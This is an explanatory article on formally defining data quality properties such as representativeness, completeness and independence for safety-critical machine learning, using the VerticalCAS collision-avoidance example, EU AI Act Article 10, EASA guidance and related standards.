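# Formal definitions of data properties for safety-critical machine learning

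## What a formal definition of a data property is

A formal definition of a data property is a statement about a dataset that is precise enough to be true or false. Engineers need such definitions when they use machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from examples, to build software for aircraft, cars or medical devices. Laws and safety standards require the examples to be complete, representative, correct and independent, but engineers mostly have to work out for themselves what those words mean for a particular dataset.

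The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the term "safety-critical" for systems whose failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. A mission-critical system is one whose failure defeats the purpose of the operation, even if nobody is hurt, as when a survey satellite can no longer point its camera at the ground. Many systems are both, and the same definitions of data properties apply to both kinds.

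### Data in place of a written specification

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the output that the developers accept as right, called the label. For a car's camera system, the input might be an image and the label "pedestrian". The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a large neural network has millions or billions of them. A training algorithm changes the parameters step by step to lower a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs lie from the labels. For n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a model f and a loss L, training lowers the average

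(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) contrasts this average with the expected loss over inputs and correct outputs as they really occur, which is what matters in use. Nobody knows the true distribution, so this expected loss can't be computed, and the average over the examples stands in for it. But the National Academies point out that even zero loss on the training data guarantees nothing about new images after deployment. The statistical guarantees that do exist rest on assumptions that are violated in practice. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that where a region of possible inputs contains no examples, the output depends entirely on the model's inductive bias, meaning how that type of function fills gaps.

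Developers therefore keep some data back from training. They use training data to set the model's parameters, and validation data to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They keep test data out of the process until the end, then use them to estimate how well the finished model performs. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance*, argue that test data should reflect the conditions of operation, whereas training data serve only to improve the model. Developers usually shuffle all the data and split them at random, which makes the training and test sets resemble each other but leaves their relation to real operation unknown.

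A conventional programmer writes instructions to satisfy a written specification, and a reviewer can compare the two. For a learned component, much of that specification is missing. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by aviation, rail and car engineers, using the word "pedestrian" as an example. A dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" must then be defined in terms of "human", and further definitions never settle the meaning. In practice, the labelled images determine what the detector will treat as a pedestrian. The white paper concludes that the dataset is part of the system's specification and must meet the same quality requirements as any other specification. The National Academies likewise write that "ML components are specified by their training data."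 If the images contain no wheelchair users, the specification omits them too, and there is no written sentence in which a reviewer could spot the omission.

### What "the data shall be representative" leaves open

The requirement "the data shall be representative" is ambiguous because "representative" has no agreed technical meaning. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) starts from six usages that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller catalogued in 1979, one of which is unsupported praise for the data. Two of the others can be measured, but they conflict. One treats a sample as a miniature of the population, with every group present in its true proportion, while the other requires the sample to cover the population's variety, whatever the proportions. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets at a large machine-learning conference in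 2021, 66 used the coverage idea and 15 the miniature, with some papers using several ideas at once. Ten simply asserted that their data were representative.

Practitioners also use "representative" in different senses. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of recommendations for building datasets, asks for similar proportions. The engineers interviewed in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) meant coverage of the situations in which the system must behave safely. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, lists another sense from epidemiology, in which a sample is representative only to the extent that it supports the question at hand. It is easier to give the two measurable ideas separate names: representativeness for matching proportions, and completeness for having enough data in every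 part that matters.

Even with its meaning fixed, a requirement for representative data must state what the data should represent. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a "representative" subset may resemble only the larger dataset it came from, and that the word alone does not settle whether it refers to anything outside that dataset. For a safety-critical system, the conditions outside the dataset matter. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the component is meant to work, and the operating distribution is how often each condition and input occurs in real use. Since nobody knows the operating distribution exactly, engineers compare data with a written estimate of it, called the target distribution.

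Kuwajima and colleagues give a small target distribution for a car's camera system. The image counts beside it in this table are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Target share | Images out of 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 440 | +4 points |
| Fine, night | 30% | 330 | +3 points |
| Rain, day | 20% | 150 | −5 points |
| Rain, night | 10% | 80 | −2 points |

Whether these images match depends on the measure. The largest difference in any row is 5 points, while the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 7 points. With a tolerance of 6 points, the images pass by the first measure and fail by the second.

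The verdict also depends on whether the claim concerns these thousand images or the fleet of cars that supplied them. The 7-point distance is exact for the images, but they are only a sample from the fleet, so their proportions may differ from the fleet's by chance. If the images are independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality puts the fleet's true proportions within 5.3 points of the observed ones, in total variation distance, at 95% confidence. (The confidence level is how often the bound would hold if engineers repeated the procedure on new samples.) The fleet could therefore lie as much as 12.3 points from the target. The images meet a tolerance of 10 points, but it remains unproved that the fleet does. With 10,000 images in the same proportions, the bound would fall to 8.7 points, which is within the tolerance.

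The phrase "the data" also doesn't specify which dataset is meant. Delseny and colleagues leave open which of the training, validation and test sets must be representative. One proposal, very controversial within their group, was to require this only of the test set. Developers could then add extra examples of rainy nights to the training set, but they would discover weak training data late, and the project would lose one layer of checking.

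### A template

These gaps suggest a general form. A data property is a predicate, a statement with blanks that becomes true or false once someone fills them:

the property holds for D exactly when d(D, r) ≤ ε.

D is a named dataset, r is the reference, d is the measure, and ε is the tolerance, the largest departure from the ideal that the definition allows. In the example, D is the set of 1,000 images, r is the target shares, and d is the total variation distance. Measures for which higher values are better also fit if d is defined as the shortfall.

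When the claim concerns the population P behind the data, the statement becomes d(P, r) ≤ ε, and nobody can evaluate it directly. A check must calculate from D an upper bound U(D) such that

Pr[d(P, r) ≤ U(D)] ≥ 1 − δ

for every P that the stated assumptions allow. The property passes if U(D) ≤ ε. The confidence level 1 − δ describes the check. The property itself is true or false whatever confidence anyone has in it. A data property becomes a data quality requirement when a particular project fills in the blanks, in prose or in a notation that software can read, and undertakes to show that it holds.

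Theoretical computer scientists have studied one case of this template closely. In *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017), a tester knows a target distribution q and receives samples from an unknown distribution p. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must accept when p equals q and reject when their total variation distance is ε or more. This doesn't specify what the tester should do when p is close to q but not equal to it, as is the case for every real dataset. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) therefore uses two thresholds, one for "acceptably close" and a larger one for "too far". Engineers also need both, because no sample of practical size will distinguish a distance of 9.99 points from one of 10.01.

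Nothing in the template supplies the values. With a tolerance of 100 points every dataset is representative, quite formally.

### VerticalCAS, an example with few inputs

Data properties are easier to define for aircraft collision avoidance than for camera images, because nobody can list everything that varies between two photographs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents VerticalCAS, an open-source system modelled on an early version of ACAS Xa, the collision-avoidance standard for large crewed aircraft. Once a second, VerticalCAS advises the pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, how to climb or descend to avoid a near mid-air collision with another, the intruder. A near mid-air collision occurs when the two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

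The system has five inputs. The table gives their ranges in the original paper and the ranges that Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026).

| Input | 2019 range | 2026 range |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship | ±8,000 ft | ±1,500 ft |
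| Vertical rate of the ownship | ±6,000 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | ±6,000 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min |
| Time remaining, τ | 0 to 40 s | 0 to 60 s |
| Previous advisory | one of nine | one of nine |

The output is a score for each of nine advisories: clear of conflict, do not climb, do not descend, climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, strengthen a climb or descent to at least 1,500, and strengthen either to at least 2,500. The advisory with the highest score goes to the pilot.

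Julian and Kochenderfer divide the possible encounters into a grid of about 36 million states. They then use dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score every advisory in every state, rewarding safety and penalising needless alerts and reversals. The resulting table is too large to store easily in certified aircraft hardware, so they train nine small neural networks to imitate it, one for each previous advisory. The states are the training inputs and the scores are the labels. The developers can therefore look up the intended output at every point of the grid, which is unusual.

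The name "VerticalCAS" still does not identify a single reference. Data that fill the 2026 altitude range cover less than a fifth of the 2019 range. In the original paper, τ is the time until loss of horizontal separation, while Stefani and colleagues define it as the time until the closest point of approach. The 2019 networks leave out the intruder's vertical rate because that study considered only intruders in level flight. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes networks that include it. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) sets that rate to zero because only the ownship manoeuvred in the earlier work it draws on.

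### Inspection, inference and outside evidence

Some properties of VerticalCAS data can be checked using only the files, such as whether every state of the grid occurs in the training set, or whether any record appears in both the training and the test set. A program can check these with certainty, so a confidence level would add nothing.

Other properties concern a population, and engineers can only infer them from a sample. One such property is that the simulator generates test encounters within 10 points of the target distribution. However many encounters the engineers examine, their conclusion has a confidence level and depends on assumptions about how the simulator draws encounters.

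Some properties cannot be established from the dataset alone. The networks might reproduce the score table perfectly even though the table recommends a poor manoeuvre, and detecting that takes knowledge of flight. The target distribution might describe last decade's traffic rather than today's. Delseny and colleagues write that if the distribution of the population is unknown, it is impossible to demonstrate that a sample represents it. An engineer in the study by Gopinath and colleagues gave an example from car-crash data. The most severe impacts destroy the vehicle's recorder, so a team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the 10% that matter most, which by this engineer's figures account for 95% of fatal accidents. Every file the team has may be in order, so it could find the gap only through another source, such as police accident reports.

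A single requirement often draws on all of these. To show that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong, a team might have experts relabel a random sample. Counting the disagreements is inspection, and using that count to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset is inference. The team also needs separate grounds for trusting the experts.

### Formal but uncheckable

A property can be precisely defined and still be impossible to check from data alone. One example is "the mean altitude error of the source of these data is below 50 feet". *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) recounts Bahadur and Savage's 1956 proof that data cannot support such a claim if the only assumption is that the mean is finite. Any check that passes bad sources at most 5% of the time also passes good ones at most 5% of the time, so it is no better than passing sources at random. This is because rare, enormous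 errors can raise the mean without appearing in the sample. If one reading in a million is wrong by 100 million feet, it adds 100 feet to the mean, but a sample of 1,000 readings will almost certainly miss it. A known limit on the size of errors removes this obstacle. If true and recorded relative altitudes both lie within ±8,000 feet, no error can exceed 16,000 feet, and an error in one reading in a million adds less than 0.02 feet to the mean.

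Independence is even harder to test. *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (Hutter, 2022) shows that no valid test can reject the hypothesis that well-shuffled data without duplicates are independent draws from one distribution. If each item may have its own distribution, no data can count against independence, because each item's distribution might have made its observed value certain. Conditional independence is also untestable, according to *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). An engineer therefore has to make further assumptions about the data to show that altitude error does not depend on the airport once the weather is known.

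In *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026) establish exactly when a useful test exists, where a useful test is always more likely to raise the alarm when the property fails than when it holds. Such a test exists only if the family of distributions with the property and the family the test should catch are a positive total variation distance apart, even after each family is expanded to include all mixtures of its members and a technical kind of limit. In one of their examples, a measurement between 0 and 1 has a mean that is either at most m₁ or at least m₂. With a single observation, the best test has worst-case probabilities of false alarm and missed alarm that add up to 1 − (m₂ − m₁). If m₁ = m₂, the sum is 1, which is no better than guessing.

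A requirement should state both the altitude limit and the gap between "acceptably close" and "too far", because it cannot be checked without them. Someone also has to justify the limit, which cannot be done from a sample of recorded altitudes.

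## Which data properties laws and safety standards require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. Most of the other texts engineers consult are voluntary standards or guidance. Engineers follow them because a regulator accepts compliance as evidence or because a customer requires it.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10(3) requires training, validation and testing datasets to be "relevant", "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", "free of errors and ...", all "in view of the intended purpose". The datasets must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", including with regard to the people on whom the system will be used. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, developers must also state their assumptions about what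 the data are supposed to measure and represent, assess whether they have enough suitable data, look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work.

Paragraph 3 names the properties. In the template d(D, r) ≤ ε, the written assumptions and the setting can help define the reference r, but the article does not specify a measure d or a tolerance ε.

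In 2026, Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the timetable but not the criteria for data. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) quotes paragraph 3 as it stood before the amendment, and the wording is identical to the current text. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Article 10 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need approval under EU product law, such as many medical devices.

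The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules for aircraft and cars under the existing aviation and vehicle laws, but Article 10 does not bind the manufacturers directly.

The last sentence of paragraph 3 allows the datasets to meet the criteria individually or in "a combination thereof". If that covers the training and test sets taken together, the test set could fail the criteria on its own. Suppose a team has 10,000 images that exactly match the target shares for a car's camera system, including 1,000 images of rainy nights, and puts all 1,000 in the training set. The combined data are representative, but the test set has no rainy nights, so the team can't use it to measure how the detector performs on them. This problem doesn't arise if "combination" refers only to merging several sources into one training set. The article doesn't make clear which reading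 is right, so a careful team would apply the criteria to the test set separately.

### The European standard that is meant to supply the detail

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the published standard and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

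The relevant draft for dataset quality is prEN 18284. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, it defines "metrics and methodology" for characteristics such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness in training, validation and test data. The description does not mention tolerances.

Davenport, who convened the working group behind the draft, outlined its contents in June 2025. The outline had separate parts for raw data and annotations, each with a clause on poisoning (deliberate data corruption). It also covered maintaining and retiring datasets, and the "semantic independence of testing data". Article 10 never requires datasets to be independent of one another. The closest the Act comes is Article 3, which defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of the system. The standard would therefore make a checkable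 requirement of something the Act only implies in its definitions.

The draft standard prEN 18284 has moved slowly. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the group was still adjusting the draft and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), on Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed it as under development in July. According to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026), the sister draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment only in October. Following prEN 18284 brings no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

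One standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October, although it failed to win enough support in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible for these standards, decided to skip the final vote whenever the enquiry goes well and deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18284 skips the vote, its first edition could contain known faults, and its definitions would probably change between editions.

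Other lists of measures already exist. ETSI, a third European standards body, has published 18 metrics for data quality in AI systems, and tests on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias, according to Markovic's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (2026). The international series ISO/IEC 5259, on data quality for machine learning, is also in print, though Part 6, on visualisation, was still at the ballot stage in February 2026. In November 2024 the European bodies began an enquiry into adopting Part 2, which contains the measures, without changes, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2*. Yicai's Chinese news item *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026) reports that European bodies have adopted Part 4, on the data quality process, as a technical reference in more than 30 countries. Such adoption does not by itself give a presumption of conformity, which depends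 on citation in the Official Journal.

### Aviation

The most detailed public text on data for safety-critical machine learning is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The second version, issued in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA says the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", but applicants can use it to prepare for approval.

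Objective DA-04 requires the applicant to write data quality requirements for all data used in training, testing and verification. The requirements must address at least:

- relevance to the intended use
- the origin of the data, and their traceability through every processing step
- the annotation process
- format, accuracy and resolution
- protection from corruption during storage, processing and transmission
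- completeness and representativeness
- the level of independence between the training, validation and test sets.

Objectives DM-01 to DM-08 cover the data throughout the project. The applicant collects data in accordance with the operating domain (DM-01) and ensures that the labels satisfy the requirements (DM-02). DM-03 to DM-05 cover preparation, from cleaning the records to transforming them into inputs that suit the learning algorithm. The applicant then divides the data into three separate sets (DM-06) and verifies them throughout the process (DM-07). Under DM-08, the applicant must check the data and confirm that the operating domain used as the reference is appropriate.

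EASA asks for particular attention to the completeness and representativeness of each of the training, validation and test sets. This is stricter than Article 10, whose clause on combining data sets might let a training set make up for a poor test set. It is also stricter than the white paper by aviation, rail and car engineers, which proposes requiring representativeness only of test data.

The paper is less specific about how to decide whether a dataset passes. For completeness, it calls for a case-by-case assessment with several methods and, usually, "extensive expert work and expert judgement". For representativeness, it lists standard statistical tests but sets no thresholds. It does advise applicants to set the requirements for choosing and verifying a technique before applying it, so that they don't justify a convenient result afterwards. The same advice applies to the tolerance, because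 a team that measures a distance of 9 points and then sets the tolerance at 10 has not tested the dataset.

EASA would ideally like the test set to consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of the aircraft's flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a model that needs more computing resources, and allows their test data to come entirely from a high-fidelity model. The VerticalCAS networks are surrogates for a score table, so their developers could test them using only the table. The applicant must then document how accurate and faithful the reference model is, which again raises the question of whether the table recommends good manoeuvres.

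Even so, EASA would not initially accept such a system in its most critical uses. Aviation engineers assign each component a development assurance level, the highest being A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning components contain no items at level A or B, and it sets similar limits for air traffic management. Applicants may not lower the level of an item inside such a component. EASA set the limit because it has little operational experience with the guidance, and because there is not yet an accepted way to show compliance with some demanding objectives at the highest levels. It will revisit the limit as it gains experience. Authorities normally expect level B software in TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry today, so the limit would exclude a learned replacement at the same level regardless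 of the quality of its data.

The concept paper is a step towards binding rules. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA describes them as a response to the chapter of the AI Act that contains Article 10. They would first support the aviation domains named in the Act and could later extend to others. The specifications are not binding unless EASA adopts them.

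The European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE are jointly writing an industry standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. It describes a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning. The joint group was still drafting it when EASA issued the concept paper, and EASA expects to refine its means of compliance as that work progresses. Neither the proposed rules nor the industry standard yet provides settled definitions to replace DA-04.

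### Cars, medical devices, defence and general guidance

For cars, the main text is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to publish and more provisional than a full international standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a dataset has its own life cycle and its own safety analysis, from which developers derive requirements for the data.

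AMLAS (*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*) is a free method for building a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. AMLAS sorts data requirements into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and developers must justify each requirement and then show that the data meet it. The development team has no access to the final verification data. AMLAS has no legal force, but unlike the legal texts, it requires developers to explain in writing why their data requirements are enough.

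The *Data Safety Guidance* of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, covers all the data on which a safety-related system depends, such as maps, configuration files and maintenance records. For each kind of data, engineers work through a long list of properties and consider what would happen if the data lacked one of them. This older approach works well for values that a program looks up, such as runway lengths, where a single error can cause an accident. In training data, a single wrong value usually matters less than a pattern across thousands of records, and the list is less useful for assessing patterns.

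In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that data should represent the intended patient population, in samples of adequate size. Another is that training and test sets should be independent. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, in which it recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected, labelled and divided their data. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

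US defence policy covers datasets in much less detail. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, and calls for auditable data sources. It does not list the properties a training set must have, so a defence contractor would have to derive data quality requirements from the conditions in which the weapon must work.

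### The properties compared

The table shows which term or provision in each text corresponds to each property. A dash means the text does not name the property among its criteria for data. The prEN 18284 column combines the published scope with the 2025 outline, so the final standard may differ.

| Property | AI Act | prEN 18284 | EU aviation paper, 2024 | AMLAS | ISO/IEC 5259-2 | SCSC | US medical principles |
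|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit for the intended use | relevant | relevance | relevance | relevance | relevance | intended use | relevant patient characteristics |
| Coverage of the operating domain | complete (one reading) | completeness | completeness | completeness | diversity | – | adequate samples |
| No missing values | complete (another reading) | not settled in scope | a kind of error | – | completeness | completeness | – |
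| Right proportions | sufficiently representative | representativeness | representativeness | balance (in part) | representativeness | – | representative |
| Correct inputs and labels | free of errors | correctness | accuracy, annotation quality | accuracy | accuracy | integrity, accuracy | best available reference |
| Independent test data | "independent evaluation" | semantic independence | no shared data points | separate verification data | – | – | independent by patient and site |
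| Protection from tampering | – | poisoned data | integrity | – | – | integrity | integrity |
| Known origin | origin of data | – | traceability | – | traceability | traceability | – |
| Still up to date | – | maintenance | timeliness | – | currentness | timeliness | – |
| Enough data | quantity | – | – | – | – | – | adequate size |

Every text in the table addresses correctness, and every text written specifically for machine learning also addresses whether the data resemble the conditions of use. Article 10 does not list timeliness among its criteria, although data that matched the operating distribution five years ago may no longer do so. Few of the texts treat quantity as a separate property. This is partly reasonable, because whether 10,000 records are enough depends on how many conditions they must cover and how small an error rate the test must detect.

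A set of formal definitions must therefore cover completeness, representativeness, correctness, independence, quantity, protection from tampering and continued validity. Relevance needs no separate measure if the team has defined the operating domain, because a record is relevant when it comes from that domain and contains the inputs the component will receive. Traceability differs from the other properties because it concerns the data's history. If a dataset's origin is unknown, nobody can show that its records are independent or that qualified people labeled them, even if the data are accurate.

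### One word, several meanings

The SCSC guidance defines data as complete when nothing is missing or lost. ISO/IEC 5259-2 likewise measures completeness by counting empty values, missing records and absent labels. EASA instead defines completeness as coverage of the operating domain, and lists missing data as a type of error under correctness.

A dataset can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, 100,000 VerticalCAS records could have a value in every field but leave half of the altitude range empty because the intruder is always above the ownship. Another dataset might cover every part of the range but lack the ownship's vertical rate in 2% of its records.

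The difference matters when repairing missing values. EASA mentions deleting the record or filling the gap, generally with the mean. Deletion may empty a rare part of the operating domain. Filling the gap may be worse. If climbs and descents are about equally common, the mean vertical rate is close to zero, so an aircraft climbing at 2,500 feet per minute would be recorded as flying level. The record would keep the scores for the original encounter, even though it now describes a different one. The dataset would be less correct but more complete in the ISO sense, so an engineer who reads only "the data shall be complete" could believe the repair was acceptable.

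EASA's paper describes representative data ambiguously, as sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" and independently from the input space. Taken literally, uniform sampling would give each of the four driving conditions in the camera example 25% of the images, whatever their target shares. The words in brackets presumably take precedence, but a supplier who follows "uniformly" will deliver a different dataset. "Balance" in AMLAS is a different property, which concerns how the samples are spread over classes and features and whether the developers can justify an uneven spread.

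EASA is also inconsistent about relevance. Objective DA-04 lists it separately from completeness and representativeness, but the suggested means of compliance treats relevance as consisting of those two properties. A team that copies both lists into its requirements will either check the same thing twice or disagree about what relevance adds.

EASA's criterion for independence is that the test set should have "no common data point" with the training and validation sets, though it might accept a certain proportion of shared data at low criticality. The US medical principles are more demanding and ask developers to consider dependence arising from the same patient, hospital or method of acquisition. Two X-rays of one patient, taken a minute apart, are different data points, so putting one in the training set and the other in the test set would meet EASA's criterion, even though a model trained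 on the first is more likely to get the second right. The phrase "semantic independence" in the outline of prEN 18284 suggests that its drafters also meant more than the absence of duplicate records.

Whichever set of definitions a project chooses, it has to write down which sense of each term it uses and translate when a supplier or an authority uses a different one.

### Does Article 10 demand the impossible?

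The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 required datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", with no qualification. Critics objected that no large dataset could comply. People make mistakes when they label images, and no collection of photographs contains everything a camera might capture.

The requirements can also conflict. Suppose dense fog at night accounts for one image in 100,000 in the target distribution, and a team wants 100 examples to cover it. The team would need 10 million images to keep the true proportions. If it instead adds 100 fog images to a well-proportioned set of 1,000, the set becomes more complete but less representative, because fog now makes up about 9% of the images and the total variation distance from the target rises to about 9 percentage points.

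The adopted wording resolves most of this. "Sufficiently" allows a tolerance for representativeness. "To the best extent possible" qualifies both freedom from errors and completeness, and "in view of the intended purpose" limits the requirement to what the system is for. The clause that allows datasets to be combined helps with the fog, at least if one dataset may supply the proportions and another the rare cases. The duty to identify gaps and say how to address them would also make little sense if datasets were required to have none. Readers who rely on summaries can easily miss these qualifications. The European Commission's non-binding summary of Article 10 calls for datasets that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors", which is close to the wording the legislators abandoned.

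The law as it stands therefore does not require the impossible, but one can still object that its qualifying phrases leave the provider to decide what is good enough. Napolitano makes this objection about fairness, arguing that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power over what the word means. The same objection applies to "sufficiently representative". Standards may not solve this problem quickly. Davenport said the working group was not standardising another paragraph of Article 10, on sensitive personal data, partly because nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

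The two main qualifications also work differently. "Sufficiently representative" fits the template directly, with an unstated tolerance ε. "To the best extent possible" compares the dataset with the alternatives. If A is the set of datasets that the provider could have obtained, it means roughly

d(D, r) ≤ min d(D′, r) + η, taken over all D′ in A,

where η is a small allowance for falling short of the best. The verdict now depends on A, and so on what counts as possible. The Act does not say whether a dataset that would double the cost of the project belongs in A.

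A poor dataset can satisfy this second condition if every alternative is as bad. For example, the team that studied car-crash recorders may have the best recordings anyone could collect and still lack the worst crashes. For a safety-critical component, the team also needs an absolute limit based on what the component must do safely. If no obtainable dataset meets that limit, the team has to narrow the operating domain or implement the function without machine learning.

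## The operating domain against which data are judged

Whether a dataset is "complete" or "representative" depends on the operating domain it is compared with, so neither property can be judged until that domain is written down. Published altitude ranges for VerticalCAS include ±8,000 and ±1,500 feet, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gives ±10,000 feet. The same records can be complete for one range and incomplete for another. Further study of the records can't show which verdict is right, because the descriptions differ on where the system has to work.

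### Ranges, constraints and frequencies

Standards call the operating domain the operational design domain, or ODD. A formal description lists parameters, such as altitude or rainfall, and gives each a range of allowed values, A₁ to Aₙ. It then adds constraints, R₁ to Rₘ, which rule out some combinations. The operating domain is the set of combinations that remain:

O = {x ∈ A₁ × … × Aₙ : R₁(x), …, Rₘ(x) all hold}.

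*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses a structure of this kind. One of its example constraints is that a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. Without constraints, the domain is a box that contains every combination of allowed values, including some that can't occur, so no dataset of real records could fill it.

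Engineers can also constrain the domain too much. In the DLR description, each aircraft climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so two aircraft can close a vertical gap at 10,000 feet per minute at most. With six seconds left they can close 1,000 feet, so an intruder 9,000 feet above is no threat. About half of the rectangle formed by relative altitude and remaining time is harmless for this reason. That half still belongs in the domain, because aircraft routinely pass far above one another and the network has to output "clear of conflict" when they do. If the description omits these encounters, nobody will check whether the network raises false alarms in them.

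Stefani and colleagues use physical constraints and an analysis of parameter dependencies to reduce the number of VerticalCAS parameter combinations that need checking by roughly 60%, while keeping every safety-relevant one. An assessor would want to know which of the dropped combinations are impossible and which are possible but harmless.

The operating domain specifies what can occur, and the operating distribution also specifies how often. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the difference with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs, although both sets cover the whole domain. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%, so a developer who had promised 90% would have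 kept the promise but failed the second test. Judging completeness therefore requires only the domain and a statement of which parts matter, while judging representativeness also requires a target distribution.

### From the aircraft down to the model

An aircraft and the learned component inside it have different operating domains. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, start with the domain of the whole product, which covers all the foreseeable conditions in which it must fulfil its missions. Engineers then allocate parts of this domain to subsystems, as they do with requirements, until they reach the machine-learning constituent. This constituent consists of one or more models, each with its own domain, and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.

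At every level, the description covers the environment (such as wind), the operation of the aircraft (such as airspeed) and the health of the system (such as whether the component must cope with a failed sensor). Each parameter has a range and, where relevant, a distribution.

The worked example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly, with speed given as a Mach number, its ratio to the speed of sound. A constituent used during take-off has a domain from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4. In the example, there are too few data from below sea level to train on, so the model's domain starts at 0 feet. A take-off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, about 11 feet below sea level, would then be inside the constituent's domain but outside the model's, and the constituent would have to use another function to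 handle it. A training set without such take-offs can be complete for the model but incomplete for the constituent, so a data quality requirement has to specify the level it applies to. The model's domain may also be larger than the system's, if developers train the model on a wider range to make it more robust.

Conditions in service can differ from all of these. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, the description is right. Otherwise a requirement is missing, and the domain should extend to, say, Mach 0.5.

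Kaakai and colleagues sort data into categories according to their relation to the domain. The examples below are for the take-off model.

| Category | Relation to the domain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner of the domain | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
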